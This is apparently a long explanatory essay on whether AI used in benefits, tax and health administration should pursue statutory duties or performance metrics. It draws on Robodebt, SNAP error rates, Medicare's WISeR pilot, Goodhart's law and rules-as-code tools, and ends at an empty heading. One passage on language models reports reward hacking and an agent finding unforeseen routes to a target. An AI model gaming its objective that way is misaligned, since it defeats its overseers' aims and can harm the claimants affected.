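# Statutory duties and performance metrics as objectives for AI in public administration

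## Legal duties, performance measures and automated decisions

Public agencies decide who receives a benefit, who owes the state money and who has committed fraud. Each agency acts under a statutory mandate, the legislation that sets out what its officials must establish, how they must do so and what they may then decide. Governments also manage these agencies by performance metrics, such as money saved or cases closed. When an agency automates part of a decision, the system's designers need a specification, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to build and check it. They can derive the specification from the statute or from the metrics, which sometimes lead to different systems.

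Automated decision-making is a wider category than AI. It means using software to make an administrative decision, or to carry out a step that largely settles one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission Australian legislation, gives data matching, preliminary assessments and final decisions as examples.

Much of the evidence on what can go wrong comes from three cases. In the Robodebt scheme, Australia's welfare agency spread people's annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment from those who did not show that the resulting figures were wrong. The scheme was unlawful, and *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a study of Australian social services, puts the sum involved at $1.8 billion.

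Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to find discrepancies in claimants' records. Between 2013 and 2015, the agency also used it to issue fraud determinations, many without human review. The state later found that most of the fully automated determinations were wrong.

The Dutch tax authority reclaimed entire years of childcare benefit from thousands of parents, often over small errors. Officials and courts at the time read the statute as requiring this. A risk-scoring model helped to select applications for checking. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

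### The parts of a benefit decision

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman receives $800 a fortnight in unemployment benefit. Under the statute, she can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces her payment by 50 cents. In one fortnight she earned $650 in a café and reported nothing. She should have received $550, so the agency overpaid her by $250. In the next fortnight she had no work and was due the full $800.

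An official who wants to recover the $250 has to start with the legal test. Legal Action Group's *Making the decision*, a guide to tribunal practice, says that a decision-maker should first identify the law that may be relevant and then resolve any doubt about what it means, and that the law then determines which facts have to be found. Because the test here concerns income in a particular fortnight, the official needs to know what she earned in that fortnight and how much the agency paid her. Her income for the year may be a reason to look further, but the test doesn't depend on it. An accusation of fraud would usually also require evidence that she knew her report was false, which payroll records don't show.

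A person who claims a benefit normally has to supply evidence that she qualifies. An agency that asserts a debt needs some material to support it, although statutes differ on who must produce what, and many allow the agency to demand documents. In a 1965 case about industrial injuries benefit, the English judge Lord Diplock said that a decision must at least rest on material that "tends logically to show" whether the relevant facts exist (reproduced in Legal Action Group's *Analysing the evidence*). If a claimant does not answer a letter, the statute may allow the agency to stop her payments, but her silence is not necessarily evidence of what she earned in a particular month.

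Even when a debt is proven, an official may have discretion over how to deal with it. Discretion is a legal power to choose between outcomes after considering the individual case, and many benefit statutes give officials some power to waive a debt or accept slower repayment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, identifies wording that creates such a power, including "the Secretary may" and standards such as the "public interest". Establishing the facts is not enough in these cases, because the official must also decide how much weight each circumstance deserves.

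The agency must then tell her what it has decided. Guidance from Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs requires a statement of reasons to give the findings on every material question of fact, which lets the recipient see any mistake the agency made. She can usually ask another official to reconsider the decision and then appeal to a tribunal. In a system of full merits review, the tribunal looks at the facts afresh and can replace the agency's decision with its own.

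### What the courts enforce

An agency that administers a statutory benefit has only the powers that legislation gives it. If the statute does not create a debt, the agency cannot create one to help the budget. Under the constitution, an elected legislature decides who is entitled to public money and who must repay it, and officials carry out those decisions.

In judicial review, a court checks whether an agency acted lawfully, which is a narrower question than whether it reached the best result. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021) sets out the main grounds for officials in Wales. They include acting outside the agency's powers, ignoring a relevant consideration or relying on an irrelevant one, skipping a mandatory procedure, and reaching an unreasonable decision. A court that finds such a fault can quash the decision, which cancels it and commonly sends the matter back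 to the agency to decide again. The court can also declare what the law is or issue an injunction. In Australia, legislation cannot remove this supervision, because the constitution guarantees what the High Court has called an "entrenched minimum provision of judicial review" (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025). In the United States, constitutional due process adds a right to notice and some opportunity to respond when government takes away a benefit a person is entitled to.

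One of the grounds, fettering, matters especially for software. An official "fetters" a discretion by applying a rigid rule where the legislature asked for judgement on the individual case, and the decision is unlawful even if the rule is sensible. The NSW Ombudsman investigated the subject after learning that Revenue NSW, a state revenue agency, was using machine technology to exercise a discretionary power to take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts.

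Courts and tribunals review only the cases that people bring. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, external tribunal review corrected 0.05% of Robodebt errors, and only for people with the resources to pursue a complaint. An agency can therefore issue large numbers of unlawful decisions for years while losing few appeals.

### Where the numbers enter a system

Finance ministries ask how much a programme will save before they fund it. Ministers and auditors later ask how many claims the agency cleared and how much money it recovered. These are reasonable questions about public money, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies that automated systems should be efficient as well as lawful. Problems arise when an agency uses such figures to decide a question that the statute should decide, which can happen at several points in a project.

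The earliest is the business case. A project may win funding based on a forecast of how many reviews it will complete and how much each will save. That forecast limits the staff time available for each case before anyone has worked out how long it takes to find the facts. An agency may also have better motives alongside efficiency. In 2021 Australia's disability insurance agency was planning to replace caseworkers' evaluations with rating scores, partly to treat applicants more equally and partly to reduce staffing costs and processing time. *The Automated Welfare State* identifies a risk that the scoring tool would not adequately reflect the legislative test. The agency shelved the plan that July.

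The choice of data can also lead a system to measure something other than what the statute specifies. Agencies prefer to use records that the government already holds, since collecting new ones costs money. A tax office may know a person's income for the year, while the benefit statute depends on fortnightly income. Dividing the year's total by 26 gives a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, but it attributes earnings to any months in which the person had no job.

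Software also needs a default for missing data. It can stop, pass the file to an official, or make an assumption. If the designers choose an assumption that favours the agency, the agency recovers more money, and the recipient has to disprove a debt that the agency has not proved, even though the legislature has not amended the law.

The choice of threshold can matter just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 of 100,000 recipients have been overpaid, and that a scoring system flags 80% of them along with 5% of everybody else. It flags 1,600 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so about three in four flags are false positives. If the agency lowers the threshold so that the system flags 95% of the overpaid and 15% of the rest, it finds 300 more overpayments but also flags 9,800 more people who owe nothing. A metric that counts detected overpayments will show an improvement. Whether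 the wrongly flagged people suffer depends on what happens after a flag. A phone call from an official does them little harm, but an automatic debt notice can do a great deal.

A machine-learned model needs a variable to predict. An agency that wants to predict fraud has records of whom its inspectors investigated and what debts they raised, but seldom of who committed fraud. A model trained on those debts will predict which debts inspectors raise, including mistaken ones, and can learn nothing directly about people who were never investigated.

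Using a proxy is not unlawful in itself, and legislatures use them too. Australia's disability pension once depended on whether a particular applicant had an 85% incapacity for work. In the 1990s the test became more abstract and began to require a minimum score on impairment tables. People can object to that as policy, but officials who apply the tables are applying the law. They would need legal authority to create similar tables themselves.

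### Fixed rules, risk scores and language models

It is common to ask what an automated system "optimizes", and the answer depends heavily on the kind of system.

In a fixed-rule system, the software follows instructions that people wrote, for example by calculating a payment from a formula in legislation. The same input always gives the same output, and the program does not search for ways to raise savings. If such a system is optimized for savings, people did that when they chose the rule, the data and the default, so their memos and budgets are better evidence of its objective than the code is.

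A machine-learned risk score is optimized only to reduce prediction error. Developers choose an outcome, and a fitting procedure uses past cases to adjust the weights on various characteristics so that they predict that outcome more accurately. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which estimates a person's risk of long-term unemployment, uses logistic regression, a standard method for turning a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability. A Flemish counterpart uses machine learning on much larger data sets. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that the Flemish tool was 2.6 times more likely to misclassify jobseekers born abroad as high-risk. People still decide where to set the threshold and whether a high score brings extra help or extra suspicion.

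Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and then typically train them further to produce answers that human raters or automated graders score highly. Those scores are themselves proxies. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning, and it can lead to "reward hacking". In a well-known example given by TDWI (2026), a trade publisher on data and analytics, a simulated racing boat went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. An agency could also give a trained language model an objective through its instructions, which might contain the text of a statute, a target for cases closed, or both. If the model works as an agent, choosing a series of steps and using other software to carry them out, it may find a route to the target that its designers had not thought of.

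Language models are also less repeatable. In evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry, the computer scientist Jie Lu contrasted machine-learning models that return consistent outputs with generative AI, which can produce different content from the same input (Parliament of Australia, *Automated decision-making*). Two people with identical files could therefore receive different answers.

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch model are good evidence about how institutions set objectives, but weaker evidence about how a present-day language model would behave under the same pressure, because the first two ran mainly on fixed rules and the third produced a score.

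### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the problem with targets, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be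 a good measure", in 1997 (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*).

The American psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) came to a similar view from social programmes, in a 1976 paper that a journal later reprinted. In what is now called Campbell's law, he argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of it comes from offices much like those that run benefits. Employment office staff held quick and ineffective interviews when they were judged by cases handled, and concentrated on the people who were easiest to place when they were judged by placements. In Texarkana, a school programme paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught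 the answers to specific test items. They defended this by pointing to the specification, in which the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that are often grouped under that one name. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy because of optimization. The administrative examples below are illustrations.

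| Variant | Mechanism | Administrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest values of a noisy proxy also chooses the largest errors | An agency pursues the largest estimated overpayments and finds that the true sums are smaller |
| Extremal | Pressure pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship fails | Faster processing goes with good service until staff have no time to read the file |
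| Causal | The authority's own intervention moves the proxy without moving the goal | An office closes files after 30 days of silence, and its count of resolved claims rises |
| Adversarial | Other people, with goals of their own, respond to the proxy | Staff on placement targets help the easiest jobseekers first |

The regressional kind can arise even when everyone acts in good faith and no one makes a mistake. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose true overpayments and estimation errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, and the errors average zero. Cases with estimates $1,000 above the average overpayment will then, on average, be only $500 above it. Better data shrink this gap, but some of it remains as long as the measure is inexact.

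Risk scores are open to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law because people can change the data the model uses. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse models that developers train on honest data and that people later try to influence by altering their own data at some cost. When that cost rises with the square of the change, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the model. Relying heavily on a few characteristics that people can alter is therefore risky.

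Optimizing a proxy does not always harm the intended goal. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes formal work that tries to separate the cases where it helps from those where it hurts. Goodhart's law also does not cover every failure. Some proxies never tracked the legal fact, even before anyone optimized them. And an agency that wanted savings and got them has met its target, even if it neglected its statutory duties. Better measurement would not help there, because the agency was pursuing the wrong objective.

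### Four views on what a system should serve

People who accept most of this still disagree about what designers should do. Some defend measurable targets, arguing that an agency can monitor and correct a well-chosen number more easily than a general instruction to obey the law. Supporters of rules as code want governments to publish legislation as executable code, which would leave agencies less room to mistranslate it. A more recent proposal, legal alignment, is to design AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods of interpretation, reading the law roughly as a competent official would. Critics of all three argue that a legal duty loses something when it becomes an objective, partly because legal language has an open texture, meaning that its words settle some cases but not others.

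## The case for measurable targets

Defenders of metrics usually begin with the trade-offs that statutes leave unresolved. A benefit statute may require an agency to pay quickly, pay accurately and prevent fraud, but it seldom specifies how much delay is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy. An agency with a fixed budget has to make that trade-off anyway. If it expresses the choice as a number, legislators and auditors can at least see it and object.

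Few statutes specify which claims officials should check first, and no agency can check them all. The scoring system in the invented example above found 1,600 overpayments and wrongly flagged 4,900 recipients. The agency would have to review about 80,000 of its 100,000 recipients at random to find as many overpayments, and about 78,400 of those reviewed would owe nothing. Anyone worried about innocent claimants therefore has a reason to favour the score, as long as a flag leads only to a fair review.

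Developers also need a measurable target, because a model's score has to predict some recorded outcome. Databases don't record whether an agency applied the statute correctly, but they may record whether an official changed an award after a review, which a model can learn to predict.

Legislators also want numbers. In May 2026 the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinizes spending for the UK House of Commons, asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) whether an overpayment rate of 2.8% was the lowest it could achieve, according to a summary of the committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026). A month later, *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, criticized the government's plan for digital services because it had no overarching metrics. The report also attacked "a supposed £45 billion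 annual productivity saving" as hype, which is consistent with its first criticism because a forecast of savings is not a measurement.

In some programmes the legislature has gone further and enacted the metric, so an agency that pursues it is also obeying the law.

### The SNAP payment error rate

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while the states decide who qualifies and for how much. The federal government therefore uses sampling to check how carefully the states spend its money.

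Every month, state reviewers draw a random sample of households that receive SNAP. They examine each file, interview the household, verify its income and other circumstances, and work out what it should have received under the rules. Federal reviewers repeat some of these reviews, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) adjusts the state's error rate for any disagreements. A larger state reviews roughly a thousand households a year.

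The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments in the sample, divided by all the benefits paid to the sampled households. The two kinds of error do not cancel out. If one household received $300 and should have had $200, while another received $100 and should have had $200, the total paid is correct but the error rate is 50%. If a household was ineligible, its entire benefit counts as an overpayment. Reviewers ignore discrepancies up to a tolerance, which was $57 in fiscal year 2025, and count larger ones in full.

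For that year, USDA (2026) put the national rate at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in over- and underpayments. The figure is not an estimate of fraud. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, attributes it to unintentional mistakes by agencies with outdated technology and too few staff.

A metric that measures the difference between what a household received and what the law entitled it to is much better than money saved. It counts both overpayments and underpayments, so a state cannot improve its score by underpaying people.

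Congress tied large sums to the error rate in the 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. From fiscal year 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027, a state's rate determines how much of its SNAP benefit costs it must pay. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) lists the payment bands and shows which one each state would fall into based on its 2025 rate, although states may use their 2026 rate instead.

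| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs in fiscal year 2028 | States, on 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | None yet, because the law delays the charge | 6, plus the District of Columbia |

The last row shows an odd feature of the law. States with the highest error rates in 2025 pay nothing until fiscal year 2029, and those with equally high rates in 2026 can wait until 2030. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that Alaska, with a rate of over 23%, benefits from this delay. A state at 13% has to pay 15% of its benefit costs, so it would have been better off for a year or two with a higher error rate.

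Near the edge of a band, a small difference in the measured rate can also greatly change what a state owes. A state that distributes $2 billion a year owes $200 million at a rate of 9.9% and $300 million at 10%. Suppose, with invented figures, that one household in five has an error equal to half the average benefit and the rest have none. The true rate is then 10%, but a random sample of 1,000 households has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Two states that perform equally well could easily land in different bands. The American Public Human Services Association, which represents the state agencies, calls the rates "complex, sensitive measures that can fluctuate significantly" in *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026).

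The most serious omission is families the state wrongly turned away, who never enter the sample because it contains only households that receive SNAP. Reviewers check refusals, terminations and suspensions in a separate sample, which produces the "case and procedural error rate", but the 2025 law does not tie the states' share of benefit costs to that rate. A state that demands more documents from applicants may therefore lower its payment error rate and pay less, even if some eligible families give up. If a family misses the deadline for its documents, the refusal may not count as an error in either sample.

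States have distorted their error rates before, when less money depended on them. The federal government used to pay bonuses for low rates and penalize high ones, and several states hired a consultant who, according to the US Department of Justice, trained their reviewers to avoid reporting errors. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal claims over the practice. This clear case of Goodhart's law affected the sampling meant to keep the states honest, and USDA considered the data so unreliable that it published no national rate for 2015 or 2016.

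It is too early to say what the new charge will do, because the 2025 rates mostly reflect how states worked before the law passed. In a survey that OPB describes, most state agencies said they were already analysing the root causes of their errors, and many planned to hire staff to reduce them. A defender of targets would hope for these responses. But the same law cut the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, so states must pay more of the cost of those staff themselves. The survey also suggested that some states could end food aid altogether, and Brookings reports that Alabama has publicly raised the possibility.

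AI could help with the first kind of response by picking out files that probably contain a mistake, so that a caseworker can correct them before payment. The benefit to applicants would depend on whether the state looked for underpayments and wrongful refusals as hard as it looked for overpayments. Of these three errors, only underpayments and overpayments affect the state's bill.

### Paying contractors for denials in Medicare

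The problem is harder in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Traditional Medicare has rarely required "prior authorization", the insurer's approval before treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies, mostly technology firms, review requests for certain services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste and fraud, and CMS encourages the companies to use AI. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews their claim before Medicare pays it.

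There is a reasonable case for the pilot. Saving money is part of its mandate, since CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) says the statute behind it authorizes tests of payment models that "reduce program expenditures, while preserving or enhancing the quality of care". Spending on some of the services is also hard to explain by medical need. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that Medicare spending per person on skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, was $143 in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma.

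The difficulty lies in how the companies earn their money. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the method, which for each refused request amounts to:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when it pays for that service in that area. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier ranges only from 90% to 100%, depending on how the company scores on measures such as accuracy and timeliness. A company earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal, with a hypothetical benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 10%, it earns $450 if it has the top score and $405 if it has the worst.

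CMS argues that other rules deter the companies from refusing requests improperly. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, CMS audits decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. A company bears the cost of those resubmissions and receives at most one payment per patient for a given service. It loses that payment if a doctor or patient wins an appeal, and CMS can withhold payments from companies that perform badly or remove them. Doctors whose requests succeed at least 90% of the time can earn an exemption from review.

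These are real safeguards, but the financial ones depend heavily on people contesting bad decisions. If a company wrongly refuses 100 of the $2,000 requests above and doctors get 60 of those refusals reversed, the company still earns $18,000 from the other 40 unless an audit catches them.

The first evidence on WISeR's effects comes from a study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash and colleagues. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which makes it more likely that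 prior authorization caused the drop. For injections, the effect shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

A finance ministry could report those figures as a success. Neprash said the study could not yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The statute requires CMS to preserve quality as well as save money, and a fall in use does not show whether quality was preserved.

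Other records give cause for concern but do not settle the question. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes letters in which CMS told one contractor in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three. CMS told another contractor that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing the government. Its account of an earlier batch, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), describes widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received in about two. These accounts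 come largely from critics and from the first months of the programme, but a metric based on averted spending would not measure the delays.

### Selecting Universal Credit claims for review

The DWP is applying a model at an earlier stage, where the defence of metrics is strongest. In November 2026, International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review in Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The DWP said staff would make all the decisions. A month earlier, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department had told an MP that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This denial covers only direct referral, so an official who reviews a claim the model selected could still refer it.

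The reviews are part of the DWP's commitment to make gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt work by the end of 2030–31. A summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments at 8.5% of spending, down from a peak of 14.7% in 2021–22. The department bases such rates on detailed checks of random samples of claims, so it cannot lower them simply by declaring more debts.

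The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had less success with an earlier model, which flagged risky requests for Universal Credit advances, loans to people waiting for their first payment. The department told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff reviewed and rejected (Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). That is at most about £700 per rejected request, and a rejection does not prove fraud.

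The DWP also estimated that fraud in advances had fallen from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap enough that fraud could have disappeared or tripled. The Public Accounts Committee (2026), summarizing the letter, noted that the department had no formal programme of random checks on advances, so it lacked the kind of measurement that makes its main overpayment rate credible.

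Random checks are also the best way to find out whom a model selects unfairly, because they include people it does not select. When MPs raised the risk of bias at an earlier hearing, the DWP admitted that its AI for choosing cases was biased but said it was still at an early stage of learning (Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*).

Even a review that finds nothing can do harm. In December 2026, *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (Disability News Service, 2026) reported a woman's account that the department had repeatedly reviewed her claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. The harm she describes came from the reviews themselves, regardless of how the department chose her claim. A savings target does not count this harm, and the earlier comparison of 4,900 unnecessary reviews with 78,400 is reassuring only if each review does little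 harm.

### Hospital waiting times and the cost of care

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, is the best-known study of gaming in public services. It examines the English health service from 2001 to 2005, when the government publicly rated hospital and ambulance organizations from zero to three stars and managers of poorly rated ones could lose their jobs. The study draws on official statistics and reports by auditors and inspectors.

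Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to fall under the limit. The share of calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. At least 25 of its patients lost some vision over two years as a result.

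Bevan and Hood complained that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because the government had invested so little in checking the figures. They had no control group and did not conclude that the improvement was fake.

Later work on the four-hour target supports its defenders by showing that a target can distort behaviour and still do more good than harm. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, estimated what the distribution of waiting times would have looked like without the target. It found that the target cut waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their mortality by 14%, even though it also led doctors to admit more people just before the deadline.

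A different failure occurs when everyone reports honestly but developers train a model on the wrong variable. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), studied a commercial risk score that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. A conventional predictive model, not a language model, produced the score by predicting how much each patient's care would cost. At one large hospital, the researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records.

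Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The model predicted costs quite accurately for both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so their lower costs did not mean they needed less care. If equally sick Black and white patients had been scored alike, the proportion of automatically referred patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

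### Whether better metrics would help

People who favour targets read these cases as arguments for measuring better. Their strongest evidence comes from Obermeyer and colleagues, who worked with the manufacturer to replace the cost variable with one that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The measured bias fell by 84%, without a new theory of medical need or a change in the law. But the repair required a record of each patient's illnesses to compare with the scores. An agency that has only its own past debts or rejections has nothing equivalent until it pays for independent checks.

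Bevan and Hood also recommended repairing targets rather than abandoning them. They wanted independent audit and less predictable monitoring, so that managers could not know exactly which figure to manipulate. The SNAP experience supports them, because federal scrutiny eventually exposed the biased reviews. Congress could fix the remaining faults in the SNAP formula by replacing the bands with a gradual scale and counting wrongful refusals towards a state's bill. For Universal Credit, the DWP could extend random checks to advances and publish how many reviews find nothing and which groups of claimants they affect.

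WISeR supports the reply least. CMS already measures its contractors' accuracy and could measure it better, but accuracy can change a contractor's fee for a refusal by no more than a tenth. CMS chose savings as the objective to reward, and the contract pays almost entirely for refusals. A more precise accuracy score would barely alter the incentive to refuse, whereas a flat fee for each correct decision, approval or refusal, would remove most of it.

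Even the best of these metrics depends on an interpretation of the law. SNAP reviewers can say that a state overpaid a household by $100 only after applying the eligibility rules to that household's circumstances. If they misread a rule in the same way as the state's caseworkers, the error rate will be low even though the payments are wrong.

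## The case for writing statutes as computer code

SNAP's eligibility rules already describe most of the calculation a reviewer uses to work out what a household should have received. Supporters of rules as code want governments to write that calculation in a form computers can run and build their systems on it. Such a system takes the facts that matter under the statute and returns the result that follows from them, rather than trying to raise a score, so its designers don't need a proxy for the legal test.

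The argument is strongest for laws such as tax rules, family benefits and pension formulas. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) calls these "algorithms in disguise" because they turn well-defined inputs into an amount and leave officials little to judge. Agencies already run these rules as software, but they don't always write the software from the statute. In French agencies, lawyers describe the rules in ordinary language, and programmers then write code from that description, often without looking at the statute. Staff interviewed for the paper said that the descriptions were often ambiguous and that programmers spent hours on the phone to the lawyers.

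Mistakes in such software can affect many people at once. In the United States, nearly a million people received the wrong pandemic relief payment, or none, because the tax authority had implemented the rules incorrectly.

### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

The idea is more than forty years old. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic in two months, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues chose the act because it was controversial, mostly self-contained and still free of case law (*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, 1986).

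They used Prolog, a language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C". Under one of their rules, slightly simplified, a person is a British citizen if he or she was born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect and had a parent who was then a British citizen or settled in the country. To establish A, Prolog works backwards and tries to establish B and C, which may be the conclusions of other rules. When it reaches a fact that no rule supplies, such as a date of birth, the program prompts the user for it.

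In the published example, the user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The user enters Peter's date and place of birth and some facts about his father, William, and the program concludes that Peter was a citizen under section 1(1). The user can then type "how" to see the rules and facts behind that conclusion, which is close to what a statement of reasons should provide. By December 1983 about 150 rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the researchers estimated that the complete act would need about 500.

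The program could not decide whether a person was of "good character", a phrase that the act does not define. It assumed that vague conditions were met and attached them to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Sergot and colleagues handled discretion in a similar way. Section 3(4) lets the Secretary of State extend a 12-month period to six years in special circumstances, and their encoding has a separate rule that applies only if the minister has decided to do so. This avoids fettering the discretion but leaves the hard part of the decision to an official.

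The rule on abandoned babies was harder to encode. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats any statement it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either qualifies, so a simple encoding treats the contrary as shown and denies the baby citizenship, the opposite of the intended result. The researchers rewrote the condition so that the presumption fails only when both parents are known and neither qualifies. A benefit system with missing data raises the same problem, because a default in the programming language can shift the burden of proof.

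The work also exposed a gap in the act, which made no provision for a foundling whose parents are later found and do not qualify. When the team demonstrated the program to Home Office officials who had helped draft the act, the discussion turned to using such programs to test legislation before it takes effect.

Sergot and colleagues tested the program on only a few cases and never meant it for everyday use. They also identified a limit that still applies. Programmers can prove a program meets its specification, but when the specification is a translation of a statute, "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

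### OpenFisca, Catala and default logic

The OECD working paper *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020) proposes that governments create an official version of their rules that computers can process, an approach known as rules as code. If officials write this version while they are drafting the law, they can settle ambiguities before the legislature votes. Several governments had already tried the approach before the paper was published, and a summary of the paper, also titled *Cracking the Code* (OECD OPSI, 2020), credits New Zealand's Better Rules programme and projects in France with early successes. People still use the term loosely. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* sets out a spectrum of legal technologies, from labels that mark the structure of a legal document to the automated analysis of rules.

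OpenFisca, an open-source platform that began in France in 2011, is among the best-known tools. Its users write tax and benefit rules as formulas in the programming language Python. They store amounts such as an earnings allowance separately, with the dates they took effect, so an official can work out what a person was due under an earlier year's rules. The same code can calculate one household's benefit or estimate what a reform would cost across a population.

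Statutes usually give a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Section 121 of the US tax code first lets people who sell their main home exclude the gain from their taxable income. A later paragraph caps the exclusion at $250,000, and another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer has to merge these provisions into one definition, which makes it hard for a lawyer to compare the code with the statute.

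Merigoux and colleagues designed the Catala language with lawyers to solve this problem. A Catala file reproduces each paragraph of the law, followed immediately by the code for it. The language uses default logic, a formal logic for conclusions that hold unless an exception applies. Its basic expression has this form:

⟨exception 1, …, exception n | condition : consequence⟩

The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, that exception supplies the result. If none applies, the result is the consequence when the condition is true, and there is no result when the condition is false. If two exceptions apply, the program stops and reports a conflict, unless the encoder has given one of them priority.

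Merigoux and colleagues also produced a computer-checked proof that a central step in turning Catala into executable code preserves its meaning. The proof starts from the Catala code, so it cannot show that whoever wrote that code understood the statute.

### Encoding a benefit rule step by step

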